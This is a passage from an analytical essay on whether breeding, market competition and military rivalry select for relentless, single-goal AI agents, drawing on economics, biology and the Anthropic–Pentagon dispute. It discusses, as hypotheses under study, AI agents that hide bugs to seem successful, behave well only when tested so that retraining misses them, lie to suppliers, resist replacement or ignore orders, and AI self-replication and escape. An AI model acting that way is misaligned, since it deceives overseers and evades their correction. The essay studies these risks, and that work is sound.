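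Hendrycks had already considered breeding and thought it would make little difference. He thought people mostly choose AI systems that keep them competitive, so natural selection acts through their choices. Boudry and Friederich reply with the history of dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators demand it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

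Airlines are a good counterexample to the claim that competition always erodes safety. But passengers learn about a crash from the news, whereas the customers of a relentless purchasing agent may never find out that it lied to a supplier, and might not object if they did. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for lethality just as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression. Trading agents that an investment fund breeds for profitability wouldn't necessarily be safe either. So when humans control how AI systems reproduce, we can't infer that selection will make the systems selfish, but breeders can still select for relentlessness if they want it.

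Where people object to the trait, modest efforts could keep it rare. Suppose relentless agents make up 10 per cent of a population and grow 5 per cent faster than the rest. After one generation their share would be 10.4 per cent. If developers also retrained 5 per cent of them to stop when told, the share would be 9.9 per cent. For a rare trait with a 5 per cent advantage, any correction rate above about 4.8 per cent per generation would stop the spread.

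### Selection for usefulness

Boudry and Friederich expect people to select AI systems that give them what they want, which for most customers is help. In the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers all push towards systems that are obedient and cooperative, to the point of being annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the same prediction. Such systems would be nearly the opposite of an AI that seeks dominance.

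Hendrycks also expects sycophancy, but treats it as an early sign of trouble. People can only reward an AI for what they notice, so selection favors AIs that seem useful as well as those that are. Suppose one coding agent admits that it couldn't fix a bug, and another hides the bug so the program seems to work. If the customer checks only whether the program runs, the second agent gets the next job. Hendrycks also suggests that an AI could avoid replacement by making its owner depend on it.

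These two accounts are more compatible than the disagreement between them suggests. Selection by users favors compliance in behavior they can see, such as stopping when told or agreeing with the boss, and has little effect on what they can't see. An agent with many context-dependent values could do very well under these conditions, since it could be deferential in conversation and persistent when writing code, but so could an agent that relentlessly maximizes approval. We can't predict from selection for usefulness which of the two we will get, but such selection does favor agents that accept at least one side constraint, which is to stop when told.

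### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a more worried analysis, *Evolvable AI*, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. They expect ecosystem selection to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, as it has in very simple digital systems. In one of these, a closed digital world called Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra, followed by parasites that exploited them.

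Tierra is good evidence that blind selection can quickly produce exploitation. It also shows that exploitation doesn't require a coherent maximizer, because Tierra's parasites were short programs that had no goals and used their neighbors' copying code.

The three scientists doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. Farmers selected cattle for milk and crops for yield, and neither trait helped them escape. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains, AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Boudry objects that chess computers are no harder to control after programmers have spent decades selecting them for greater ability. This shows that ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. However, the comparison is less reassuring for the systems now in use, because an agent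 that negotiates or writes software has a use for knowledge about its operators and a chess program doesn't.

They also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for whatever evades it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that, in the earlier example of developers who retrain one relentless agent in twenty, a few relentless agents behave well whenever developers test them. Retraining never reaches these agents, so they keep their full 5 per cent advantage while the detectable ones decline. The correction rate falls towards zero, even though the developers work as hard as ever.

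Boudry and Friederich anticipated part of this. They wrote that an agent that hides its selfishness from a breeder must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also saw no reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without the makers noticing and selecting against it. The first point is correct, but if training occasionally produces an agent that is relentless and careful during tests, selection doesn't have to create those traits, only make them more common.

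Much of the exchange concerned how close AI already is to an ecosystem. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry noted that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and that even if its developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for offensive capability. Boudry answered that this is still breeding with many breeders, just as medieval farmers chose separately and produced different breeds because their aims differed. He drew the same conclusion about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify themselves and produce offspring, because people choose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

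Selection by many different breeders should produce a variety of AI agents. If hospitals, banks and game studios select for different qualities, no single type needs to take over. The prediction fails if every breeder wants the same thing, such as the most profitable agent.

Boudry condensed his objections in a July 2026 letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered partly by appealing to the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against grave threats. This principle supports regulation, but it isn't evidence of which traits will spread. More relevantly, they argued that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare and catastrophic failures, and that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and by exploiting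 security flaws in other computers. They concede that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities make a transition to an ecosystem possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that breeders selected animals by their outward behavior for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also argued that language models don't deceive in the biological sense, because whether a model fools anyone has no effect on its future propagation. This last claim seems too strong, because a developer is more likely to build the next version from a model that gets better reviews by overstating its success.

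Both sides think that self-replicating AI in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing it. He expects that some systems will escape eventually, but that the result will resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping to find the escaped systems. Those systems might also struggle on their own. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that return to the wild, finds that domestication can limit how well organisms do there but is not always a one-way process.

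Rana and Singh complained that nobody had said how to tell a breeder setting from an ecosystem. They proposed that regulators check whether a system can create new instances, keep inherited traits, vary, face selection and act on the outside world. Developers would keep lineage records for prompts, memories, adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and merged models. Such records would also help test the selection argument by showing whether the agents that spread are more relentless than those they replace.

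Boudry describes the goals of current AI systems as narrow and dependent on context, and those of evolved creatures as drives that stay the same across contexts. He concedes that millions of rounds of selection in the wild could produce a unified AI agent with drives of its own. But he calls the goals of evolved creatures "bundles" of drives, and he is surely right. Humans are the product of a very long period of blind selection, and they feel hunger, fear, curiosity and love without adding them up into one quantity. If AI went through the same process, we should expect it to want to survive but would have little reason to expect it to want only one thing.

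### Luck when few lineages compete

The replicator equation leaves out chance, which can overwhelm selection in a small population. Biologists' rule of thumb is that an advantage s makes a visible difference only if s multiplied by the effective population is at least about 1. The effective population is roughly the number of members that succeed or fail independently. A 5 per cent advantage therefore needs about 20 independent lineages, and a 1 per cent advantage about 100.

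A standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura illustrates the difference. If five equally large lineages compete and one has a 5 per cent advantage, it has about a 24 per cent chance of eventually taking over, compared with 20 per cent by luck alone. With 1,000 lineages, the chance is about 9.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent. Most new variants still die out early in the larger population, but the advantage makes success about 95 times as likely there, compared with 1.2 times among five lineages.

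Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, so selection among these models is probably too noisy for a small advantage from relentlessness to matter. A lawsuit, a delayed chip order or a lucky research result could easily matter more. Running a million copies of a model does little to reduce this noise, because its developer can replace them all at once. But a large advantage, such as one that doubled a model's growth, would outweigh the noise even among five lineages. A relentless system could also win by luck. If one of the five lineages is relentless for reasons unrelated to competition, it has about a one in five chance of taking over anyway.

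There could be many thousands of independently managed prompts, adapters and agent setups, so selection among them could act on much smaller advantages than selection among base models. Competition could therefore select efficiently for relentlessness if it depends mostly on how firms instruct and equip their agents, but if it depends mostly on the base model, there are very few candidates to select from.

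Deliberate testing changes this calculation, because a developer can try a system many times before deciding whether to copy it. To distinguish an agent that succeeds on 55 per cent of tasks from one that succeeds on 50 per cent, a developer needs to run each on about 1,600 tasks, which is easy with software. Developers can therefore select precisely for whatever they measure. Few measure relentlessness, so it would have to spread by improving scores on something else, such as sales or completed tasks.

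### Copying fidelity in firms and software

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different difficulty in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Firms compete, fail and occasionally produce spin-offs, but a spin-off may not resemble its parent much, because much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, who can't be duplicated. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, so a useful gene can last long enough for it to spread and for other genes to build on it.

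This objection doesn't seem to apply to software at all, since a computer can copy a model's weights perfectly any number of times. Copying can even be too accurate for evolution, which needs variation. Yudkowsky pointed out that the designer of a self-replicating machine could encrypt its instructions so that any error would ruin the copy, leaving no working variants for selection to act on. AI systems do vary, but mainly because people and other AI systems change them on purpose.

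The objection applies again when a developer trains a new model from scratch. The new model may inherit its predecessor's architecture, data and training methods, but it doesn't inherit the weights, and it could treat side constraints quite differently. If only 80 per cent of a difference in relentlessness survived each replacement, about 11 per cent of the original difference would remain after ten replacements.

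Selection on behavior may have to happen mostly while a single base model is in use, because the same prompts may produce different behavior in the next model. Suppose a firm uses the same base model for a year and replaces its agents' prompts every week, keeping more of the ones that perform well. In 52 generations, a relentless style with a 5 per cent advantage would grow from 1 per cent of the firm's agents to about 11 per cent. With daily replacement, it would pass 99 per cent in a little over six months.

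Yudkowsky was mainly asking whether selection could build complex new adaptations, which takes many successive improvements. The selection argument can start with agents that are already relentless, and requires only that they become more common. For that, a trait has to survive copying just long enough to spread, which takes less time when its advantage is larger. With a 20 per cent advantage, a trait goes from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population in about 50 generations instead of 190.

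## Market selection among firms and their agents

A relentless agent could also spread because the firms that use it make more money. Suppose two wholesalers each spend $10 million a year on stock. One uses an agent that haggles until a supplier won't go any lower, and the other uses an agent that accepts any fair offer. If the first agent saves 2 per cent, its owner has an extra $200,000 a year to spend on warehouses, lower prices and more copies of the agent. The second wholesaler may then lose its customers or switch to the same agent, and either outcome makes relentless agents more common.

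The idea that competition selects for AI agents that maximize a single goal is a version of the market selection hypothesis, the claim that competition removes firms or traders that do not behave as if they maximized profit or expected utility. Economists have argued about the hypothesis since 1950, and some have proved theorems about when it holds.

### Survivors that behave as if they maximized

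The market selection hypothesis began as a defense of the assumption that firms maximize profit. Critics had objected that managers lack the information and tools to make the necessary calculations. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) recounts Milton Friedman's 1953 reply that a firm whose behavior happens to be consistent with maximizing its returns will prosper and gain resources to expand, while other firms lose resources. Economists could therefore make predictions as if every firm maximized profit, even if managers relied on habit or luck.

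The hypothesis predicts only that surviving firms behave as if they maximize profit. It doesn't predict what goes on inside them, which limits what we can infer from it about AI. A firm whose agents had many values could survive as long as their combined decisions made enough money.

Armen Alchian had made a more cautious version of the argument in 1950. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes a passage in which he compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not as well as possible. If every purchasing agent on the market refuses to lie to suppliers, the best of them will win. Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that come close to the optimum will survive in the long run.

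Later economists found that the result depends on the kind of market. In Nelson and Winter's model, profit maximizers take over because they have the most earnings to reinvest, but the model assumes that prices are fixed and that all firms have the same technology. Blume and Easley found in 2002 that when prices respond to what firms do, the most profitable way to run a firm can change as capital moves between firms. The process may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

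Market power creates another exception. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm can gain an edge through spite. Suppose two firms would each earn $10 million, but one floods the market with cheap goods, which cuts its own profit to $8 million and its rival's to $5 million. This lowers the spiteful firm's chances of survival, but it lowers its rival's chances more. This exception could matter in markets with only a few large AI companies. It gives no reason to expect competition to favor restraint, however, because the behavior that beats profit maximization here is more aggressive.

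### Why profit maximizers go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, each firm has a reserve of capital and goes bankrupt if it runs out. The firm's earnings fluctuate randomly around a positive average. Its manager decides how much to pay out to the owners and, within limits, how much risk to take. Profit is the expected present value of all future payouts.

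Extra capital becomes less useful as the reserve grows, so at some point a dollar is worth more paid out to the owners than kept in the firm. A profit maximizer therefore pays out nothing while the reserve is below a critical level and everything above that level, which keeps the reserve from ever growing past it. Each time the reserve reaches that level, a run of losses might wipe it out before it recovers. Because the firm faces this risk repeatedly, it eventually fails with probability 1, and its expected lifetime is finite.

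A firm that pays out less than it earns can last forever. If average earnings are m a year, payouts are w, the starting reserve is y and the variance of yearly earnings is s, then for m greater than w:

probability of never failing = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

For example, suppose a firm earns $10 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and pays out $5 million a year. Its chance of never failing is about 86 per cent if it starts with $20 million and about 98 per cent if it starts with $40 million.

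When firms differ in productivity, the best ones can attract investors without maximizing their returns, because they can pay the going rate and add what is left to their reserves. Dutta and Radner then let new firms enter in every period. The number of surviving profit maximizers stays roughly constant because they keep failing, while the number of firms that will never fail keeps growing, so the profit maximizers' share of all firms falls towards zero.

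The share of profit maximizers could take a very long time to fall. If ten profit maximizers with an average life of 20 years enter each year, along with one firm that never fails, there will be about 200 of each after 200 years. After 1,800 years, profit maximizers will still make up a tenth of all firms.

Dutta and Radner's theorem counts against profit as the goal of long-lived firms, but not against their having a single goal, so it isn't good news for people who worry about maximizers. Profit maximizers fail because they stop accumulating capital when they have enough, and the survivors in the example never stop. An AI-run firm that paid its owners just enough to keep them happy and hoarded the rest would fit the description of a survivor quite well, and it could also be a coherent maximizer. If the available ventures never change, the policy with the best chance of survival is to pay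 out nothing and choose the venture with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. Shareholders might replace a manager who hoarded too much, a possibility that Dutta and Radner mention but leave out of their model.

An observer could also easily misjudge the values of an agent in this model. The profit maximizer is cautious when its reserve is almost gone, but near the critical level it picks the option with the highest average earnings, even if the risk is high. Someone who saw only a few of its decisions might conclude that it valued safety in some contexts and growth in others, although it had the same single goal throughout.

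### Copying firms and copying software

Dutta and Radner found one case in which the market does select profit maximizers. If anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, no investor will put money into a firm that offers less than the maximum return. If there is any delay in copying, the market no longer selects profit maximizers.

AI brings the economy closer to this case, because people can copy software exactly. But a rival that rents the same purchasing agent on the same day still has to find warehouses, customers and computing power. Rapid copying would spread the agent without giving any firm a lasting advantage, because all of them would soon have it.

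*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that compares markets with machine learning, explains why bankruptcy is a poor guide to what a firm did wrong. A firm makes millions or billions of decisions, and its failure is a single piece of feedback on all of them. If the wholesaler with the relentless agent fails, the cause might be the agent, a bad location or a new tax. A manager who tries two purchasing agents on the same orders will learn far more about them in a week. Most selection among agents will therefore probably happen inside firms, where managers can measure savings directly, and much less through the failure of whole firms.

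### Accurate and patient traders

The hypothesis has its strongest mathematical support in financial markets. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates it with traders who repeatedly bet on which of two events, A or B, will happen next. One asset pays if A happens, and another pays if B happens. Each trader saves the same share of wealth in every round and divides the savings between the two assets in proportion to how likely the trader thinks each event is.

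Suppose the true chance of A is 50 per cent. One trader knows this, and another thinks it is 60 per cent. When A happens, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. When B happens instead, the ratio is multiplied by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. One A and one B together raise the ratio by about 4 per cent. If the traders start with equal wealth, the accurate one will typically have 99 per cent of the total after about 225 rounds.

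Patience matters too. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = ln β − I

Here β measures patience, and in this example it is also the share of wealth that the trader saves. The term I measures the error in the trader's beliefs. It is the average of ln(true probability ÷ believed probability), weighted by the true probabilities, and is zero when those beliefs are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. In the example, the mistaken trader's error is about 0.02. If the mistaken trader saves 98 per cent of wealth each round and the accurate trader saves only 95 per cent, their indices are about −0.041 and −0.051, so the mistaken trader ends up with all the wealth.

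Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among equally patient traders who choose their own savings, those who predict most accurately prosper most. Blume and Easley (1992) had earlier proved that if all traders follow the same savings rule, those who bet for long-run growth end up with all the wealth, but if nobody bets that way, traders with inaccurate beliefs may survive. Some rational ways of investing even lose to rules that no rational trader would follow.

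These theorems also require a complete market, in which traders can bet on every possible event. In an incomplete market, over-optimistic traders may push the price of an asset so high that accurate traders sensibly spend more now and save less, and so lose their share of the wealth. The 2006 results also assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. If the economy keeps growing, traders' attitudes to risk affect their survival as well.

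Even where selection works, it can be slow. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) studies investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. When the investors have identical preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually vanish, but in Yan's calibrations the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate. In the betting example, a trader who puts the chance of A at 52 per cent instead of 60 would take about 5,700 rounds to fall from half of the wealth to 1 per cent.

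AI agents betting on something that resolves every 15 seconds could complete 5,700 rounds in a day. But faster trading wouldn't help with Yan's question, because evidence about economic growth arrives slowly. So we should expect strong selection among agents that make frequent decisions with quick results, such as setting prices or placing advertisements, and weak selection among agents that make long-term plans.

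The traders in the 2006 result and in Yan's model all maximize expected utility already, so competition among them rewards accuracy and patience but can't reward coherence. In the 2006 model, how much a trader spends affects its survival, but its reason for wanting wealth doesn't. An agent that used 5 per cent of its resources each year to help its users would lose ground to an equally accurate agent that used 2 per cent, whatever the second agent hoped to do with its savings.

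Blume and Easley describe one result, from Condie in 2008, that compares expected-utility maximizers with traders who consider a whole range of probabilities and choose the portfolio with the best worst case. These traders can survive alongside maximizers with correct beliefs if the economy as a whole carries no risk, but they generally vanish if it does. They either avoid the risk and miss the reward for bearing it, or take some and behave like traders who are too pessimistic. This is evidence that a market can drive out traders who depart from expected-utility maximization. However, it concerns only one kind of caution, and an agent with several values need not be pessimistic about money.

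### Corporations run by AI agents

Selection could also act on organizations made up of many agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Whoever had its master digital key could spend its money and give other agents limited permissions.

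AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and courts can't deter an agent if nobody can tell where it ends and the next begins. Arbel and his co-authors want to solve this legal problem. They predict that A-corps would organize themselves into stable units with coherent goals, for two reasons.

An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the agent that controls an A-corp has an incentive to be careful with the key. In the article's example, one copy of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy has the key, it might let the Copenhagen copy research the price of a car to the airport but not spend money freely. It would give broad powers only to agents it was confident shared its goals.

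Selection happens when agents misjudge whom to trust. If an agent gives full control of an A-corp to another agent with conflicting goals, each has reason to spend its money before the other does. The A-corp then runs out of assets, can't pay for computing power and effectively shuts down. Over time, the surviving A-corps would be those that pursue a coherent set of goals.

This is one of the most direct arguments that competition produces coherence, but the coherence belongs to the organization. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to employ agents that don't share their managers' goals. The A-corps would give these agents narrow permissions and, in return for their work, a small share of the resources to use as they like. An A-corp could run a warehouse single-mindedly even if most of its agents had no interest in warehouses. Arbel and colleagues also expect some pressure on the agents,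 because A-corps whose members care about the organization should work better. But an agent could care about its employer and about other things too, as many human employees do.

The prediction that divided A-corps will collapse also seems too strong. Two managers with different goals could agree on a budget, require both to approve large payments, or divide the profits, as human business partners often do. Competition would then favor organizations that settle their internal conflicts, whether through compromise or by sharing a single goal.

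Arbel and colleagues see coherence as a safety advantage, because a coherent A-corp will respond to fines and damages even if none of its agents cares about the law. But these penalties deter an A-corp only if it has enough to lose. Suppose it has $50,000 and considers a scheme with a 90 per cent chance of earning $20,000 and a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage. With limited liability, it can lose only its $50,000, so the scheme earns it $13,000 on average. A relentless A-corp would therefore go ahead, even though the scheme loses $82,000 on average when the full damage is counted. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability as a default, but note that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and that lawmakers could extend this.

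### A developer drops its commitment to pause

Competition can also change the developers that decide what kinds of agents exist. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, dropped a side constraint on itself, its unilateral commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

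Critics saw a company giving in to the race it warns about. On either reading, competition weakened a side constraint. But this wasn't selection in the strict sense, because no careful developer went out of business and was replaced by a careless one. Anthropic changed its policy first. That is more worrying in one way, since firms that anticipate competition can drop their constraints much faster than bankruptcies could remove them. It is also only one decision, and we can't know how a pause would have affected the company.

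The decision is weak evidence about the goals of Anthropic's models. A company can refuse to promise a pause and still train its models to stop when told. A company that drops a unilateral commitment can also still make a joint one, which would put each developer at less of a disadvantage because its rivals would have to stop too.

### What buyers want besides profit

A firm that cares only about profit may prefer an agent that isn't relentless. Suppose the wholesaler's haggling agent, which saves $200,000 a year, has a 5 per cent chance each year of telling a lie that leads to a $5 million settlement. The expected cost is $250,000 a year, so the wholesaler would do better with the agent that accepts fair offers. It might do better still with one that haggles hard but never lies. Competition among firms can therefore select for side constraints in their agents if breaking those constraints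 is expensive.

Arbel and colleagues expect lenders and customers to look for A-corps with good reputations and enough money to pay compensation. When the stakes are high, they may refuse to deal with any others. An A-corp that plans to stay in business therefore has a reason to keep its promises, even when breaking one would be profitable in the short run.

Arbel and colleagues don't think this demand is enough, and they would eventually have the law require AI agents to register and businesses to check the agents' credentials. A pedestrian injured by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the car's operator. Some agents will lie about who they are. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer not to know, and even honest businesses may avoid checks that cost money and could make them responsible for what they find. The wholesaler's calculation also depends on how often suppliers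 discover lies. If they discovered only one in five, the chance of a settlement would fall to 1 per cent and its expected cost to $50,000, and the relentless agent would again be the better buy.

Buyers can also limit what an agent does without changing its disposition. An A-corp could give an agent a digital token that lets it approve purchases up to $100. The bank would reject anything larger, so even a relentless agent couldn't spend more, however much it would gain. But the limit wouldn't stop an agent from lying to get a better price on a $90 order.

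## Military selection among states

In the military version of the selection argument, a state that hands decisions to fast AI systems that have no moral constraints defeats or deters states that wait for human approval or rule out certain methods. Those states then copy it or fall under its control. Such systems would therefore spread even if every government would rather not use them.

### From Waltz to AI

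Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explains military selection among states by comparing them to firms in a market. No higher authority protects states, so each has to look after itself, and those that do it badly suffer. States therefore copy the weapons and methods of the most successful, and rivals come to resemble each other.

In 2015 Allan Dafoe used a similar mechanism to explain why technology can seem to develop beyond anyone's control. A society may in principle be free to reject a new technology, but not if doing so would leave it poorer or weaker than its rivals. Dafoe called this "military-economic adaptationism". The theory can hold for the world as a whole even if people in any one country argue about a technology and shape how it develops.

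Hendrycks applies the idea to AI. He expects states that fear falling behind to give AI systems more and more control over their armed forces, just as he expects firms to drop human approval to keep up with each other. Neither Waltz nor Dafoe claims that the winning technology will have a single goal, so the military version of the argument mainly supports a prediction about relentlessness. The argument depends on how often states lose everything, how well the survivors copy the winners, and whether speed favors delegation.

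### How often states die

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died about once every three years, and about a quarter of all states died violently.

This selection is still slow. There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now, so the average state had about a 0.5 per cent chance of ceasing to exist in any year. If states with a better way of fighting had faced only half that risk, their ratio to other states would have taken about 280 years to double. But counting states understates the effect, because conquerors gain land and people. In Europe between 1490 and 1790, for example, states that grew through war tended to grow further.

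Military selection among states has almost stopped. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. Fazal later credited a norm against conquest, helped by nuclear weapons and by trade, which gives countries access to each other's resources without war. States still seize land, but recently they have mostly aimed at small areas and tried to avoid war. New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* describes a data set of 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Fazal warns that the norm could collapse if other countries let Russia absorb Ukraine.

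It's also unclear that the states that die are the weak ones. Fazal (2004) found only a weak relationship between power and survival. The states most at risk were buffer states, which lie between two rivals, as Poland did when its neighbors divided it up in the eighteenth century. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, often after nationalist resistance. Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) used a broader definition that includes territories without diplomatic recognition, and found that strength was unrelated to state death and that winning wars was not associated with living longer. According to a note on the book from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, defeat does raise the risk of death. These findings are compatible if the states that stay out of wars live longest, but that would be a poor reason to predict that selection favors aggression.

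### Copying instead of dying

Waltz's mechanism depends on states copying each other, and there is some evidence that they do. It doesn't require many states to die, and Waltz pointed out that far fewer states die than firms. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that they adopt it faster when competition between states is more intense. A government can adopt new technology within a few years and without fighting anyone.

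But a state that wants to copy a winner has to work out why it won. Suppose a country wins a border clash using an air-defense system that fires quickly because it doesn't wait for human approval, and that has no rule against firing near airliners. Its neighbors can see that the system won, but probably not which feature mattered. If they buy the same system, they get both features, even if only the speed was useful, but if they build their own, they can copy the speed and add the rule. Imitation therefore spreads ruthlessness most reliably when states buy from the same supplier, because they then get exact copies of the software.

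States also copy what they expect to work, and wars are too rare to correct many of their mistakes. Domestic politics limits imitation too. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* argues that civilian leaders' decisions and society's broader values constrain how armed forces change their methods. Imitation is therefore less reliable than conquest at selecting the traits that win wars, though it is much faster.

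### Does speed favor delegation?

The need for speed clearly favors delegating some tasks to machines. A missile that travels one kilometer a second and appears on radar 30 kilometers away arrives in 30 seconds. An officer who needs 20 seconds to approve each interception can deal with one such missile but not five at once. But when the decision is whether to go to war, an extra hour usually does little harm, and a mistake does far more. If a machine assessed 1,000 alarms a year and wrongly attacked in response to one in 10,000, it would start a fight by accident about once a decade.

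Delegation could also help a state deter its enemies. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) mentions experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans have less control. Payne also cites warnings that machines could act faster than humans can deliberate and destabilize deterrence. So far governments have resisted the pressure to delegate decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of these decisions. Such promises are easy to break, and even if states keep them, AI systems could still shape the options that leaders see.

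The need for speed gives states a reason to remove human approval, but little reason to remove constraints on what their systems may do. Software can check a rule such as "never fire at an airliner" in a few milliseconds, though following the rule may mean missing some targets. A state could therefore delegate heavily to systems with many side constraints, and competition would weaken only the constraints that cause states to lose battles.

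### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces also select AI systems when they buy them. In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, penalized Anthropic for limiting what the Pentagon could do with Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out most of the facts.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance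 AI would make possible.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. He also told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3.

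Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and violated the supply-chain statute. But the Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a separate 2018 law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree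 to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

This is good evidence that a powerful buyer can select against constraints that a developer sets. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, much of that pressure would remain, because the California judge accepted that the department is free to choose another vendor. The Pentagon's threat to cut Anthropic off from its contractors went further, since Anthropic could have lost customers who had no objection to its terms. Other developers will have noticed this pressure. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

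The pressure also had limits. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, and within weeks the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. The California order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. A supplier with a good enough product can apparently keep some constraints that would cause a weaker supplier to fail.

However, the dispute is very weak evidence about the values of AI models, because the two prohibitions were terms in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Deleting both clauses would not have changed the model's weights. A smaller incident in the court record is more relevant, because a customer's needs did change what a model would do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude,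 which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. But refusing fewer questions about disease does not bring a model closer to having a single goal.

### Commanders want obedience

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic also suggests that armed forces would reject a maximizer if they recognized one. The memorandum behind the designation warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and of a supplier that might alter the model during a military operation. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could do this, but a buyer could reasonably fear it. At the appeals court hearing in May, one judge worried that the model was unpredictable and another called it a black box, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds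 to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

These objections apply to any system that might put something else ahead of its orders. An agent with a final goal of its own is the extreme case. If it valued winning above everything, it might ignore a ceasefire. If it valued its own survival, it might refuse a mission that would destroy it. Commanders also have to coordinate thousands of units, which they can't do if each pursues its own idea of victory. We should therefore expect military buyers to select for agents that follow orders and stop when told.

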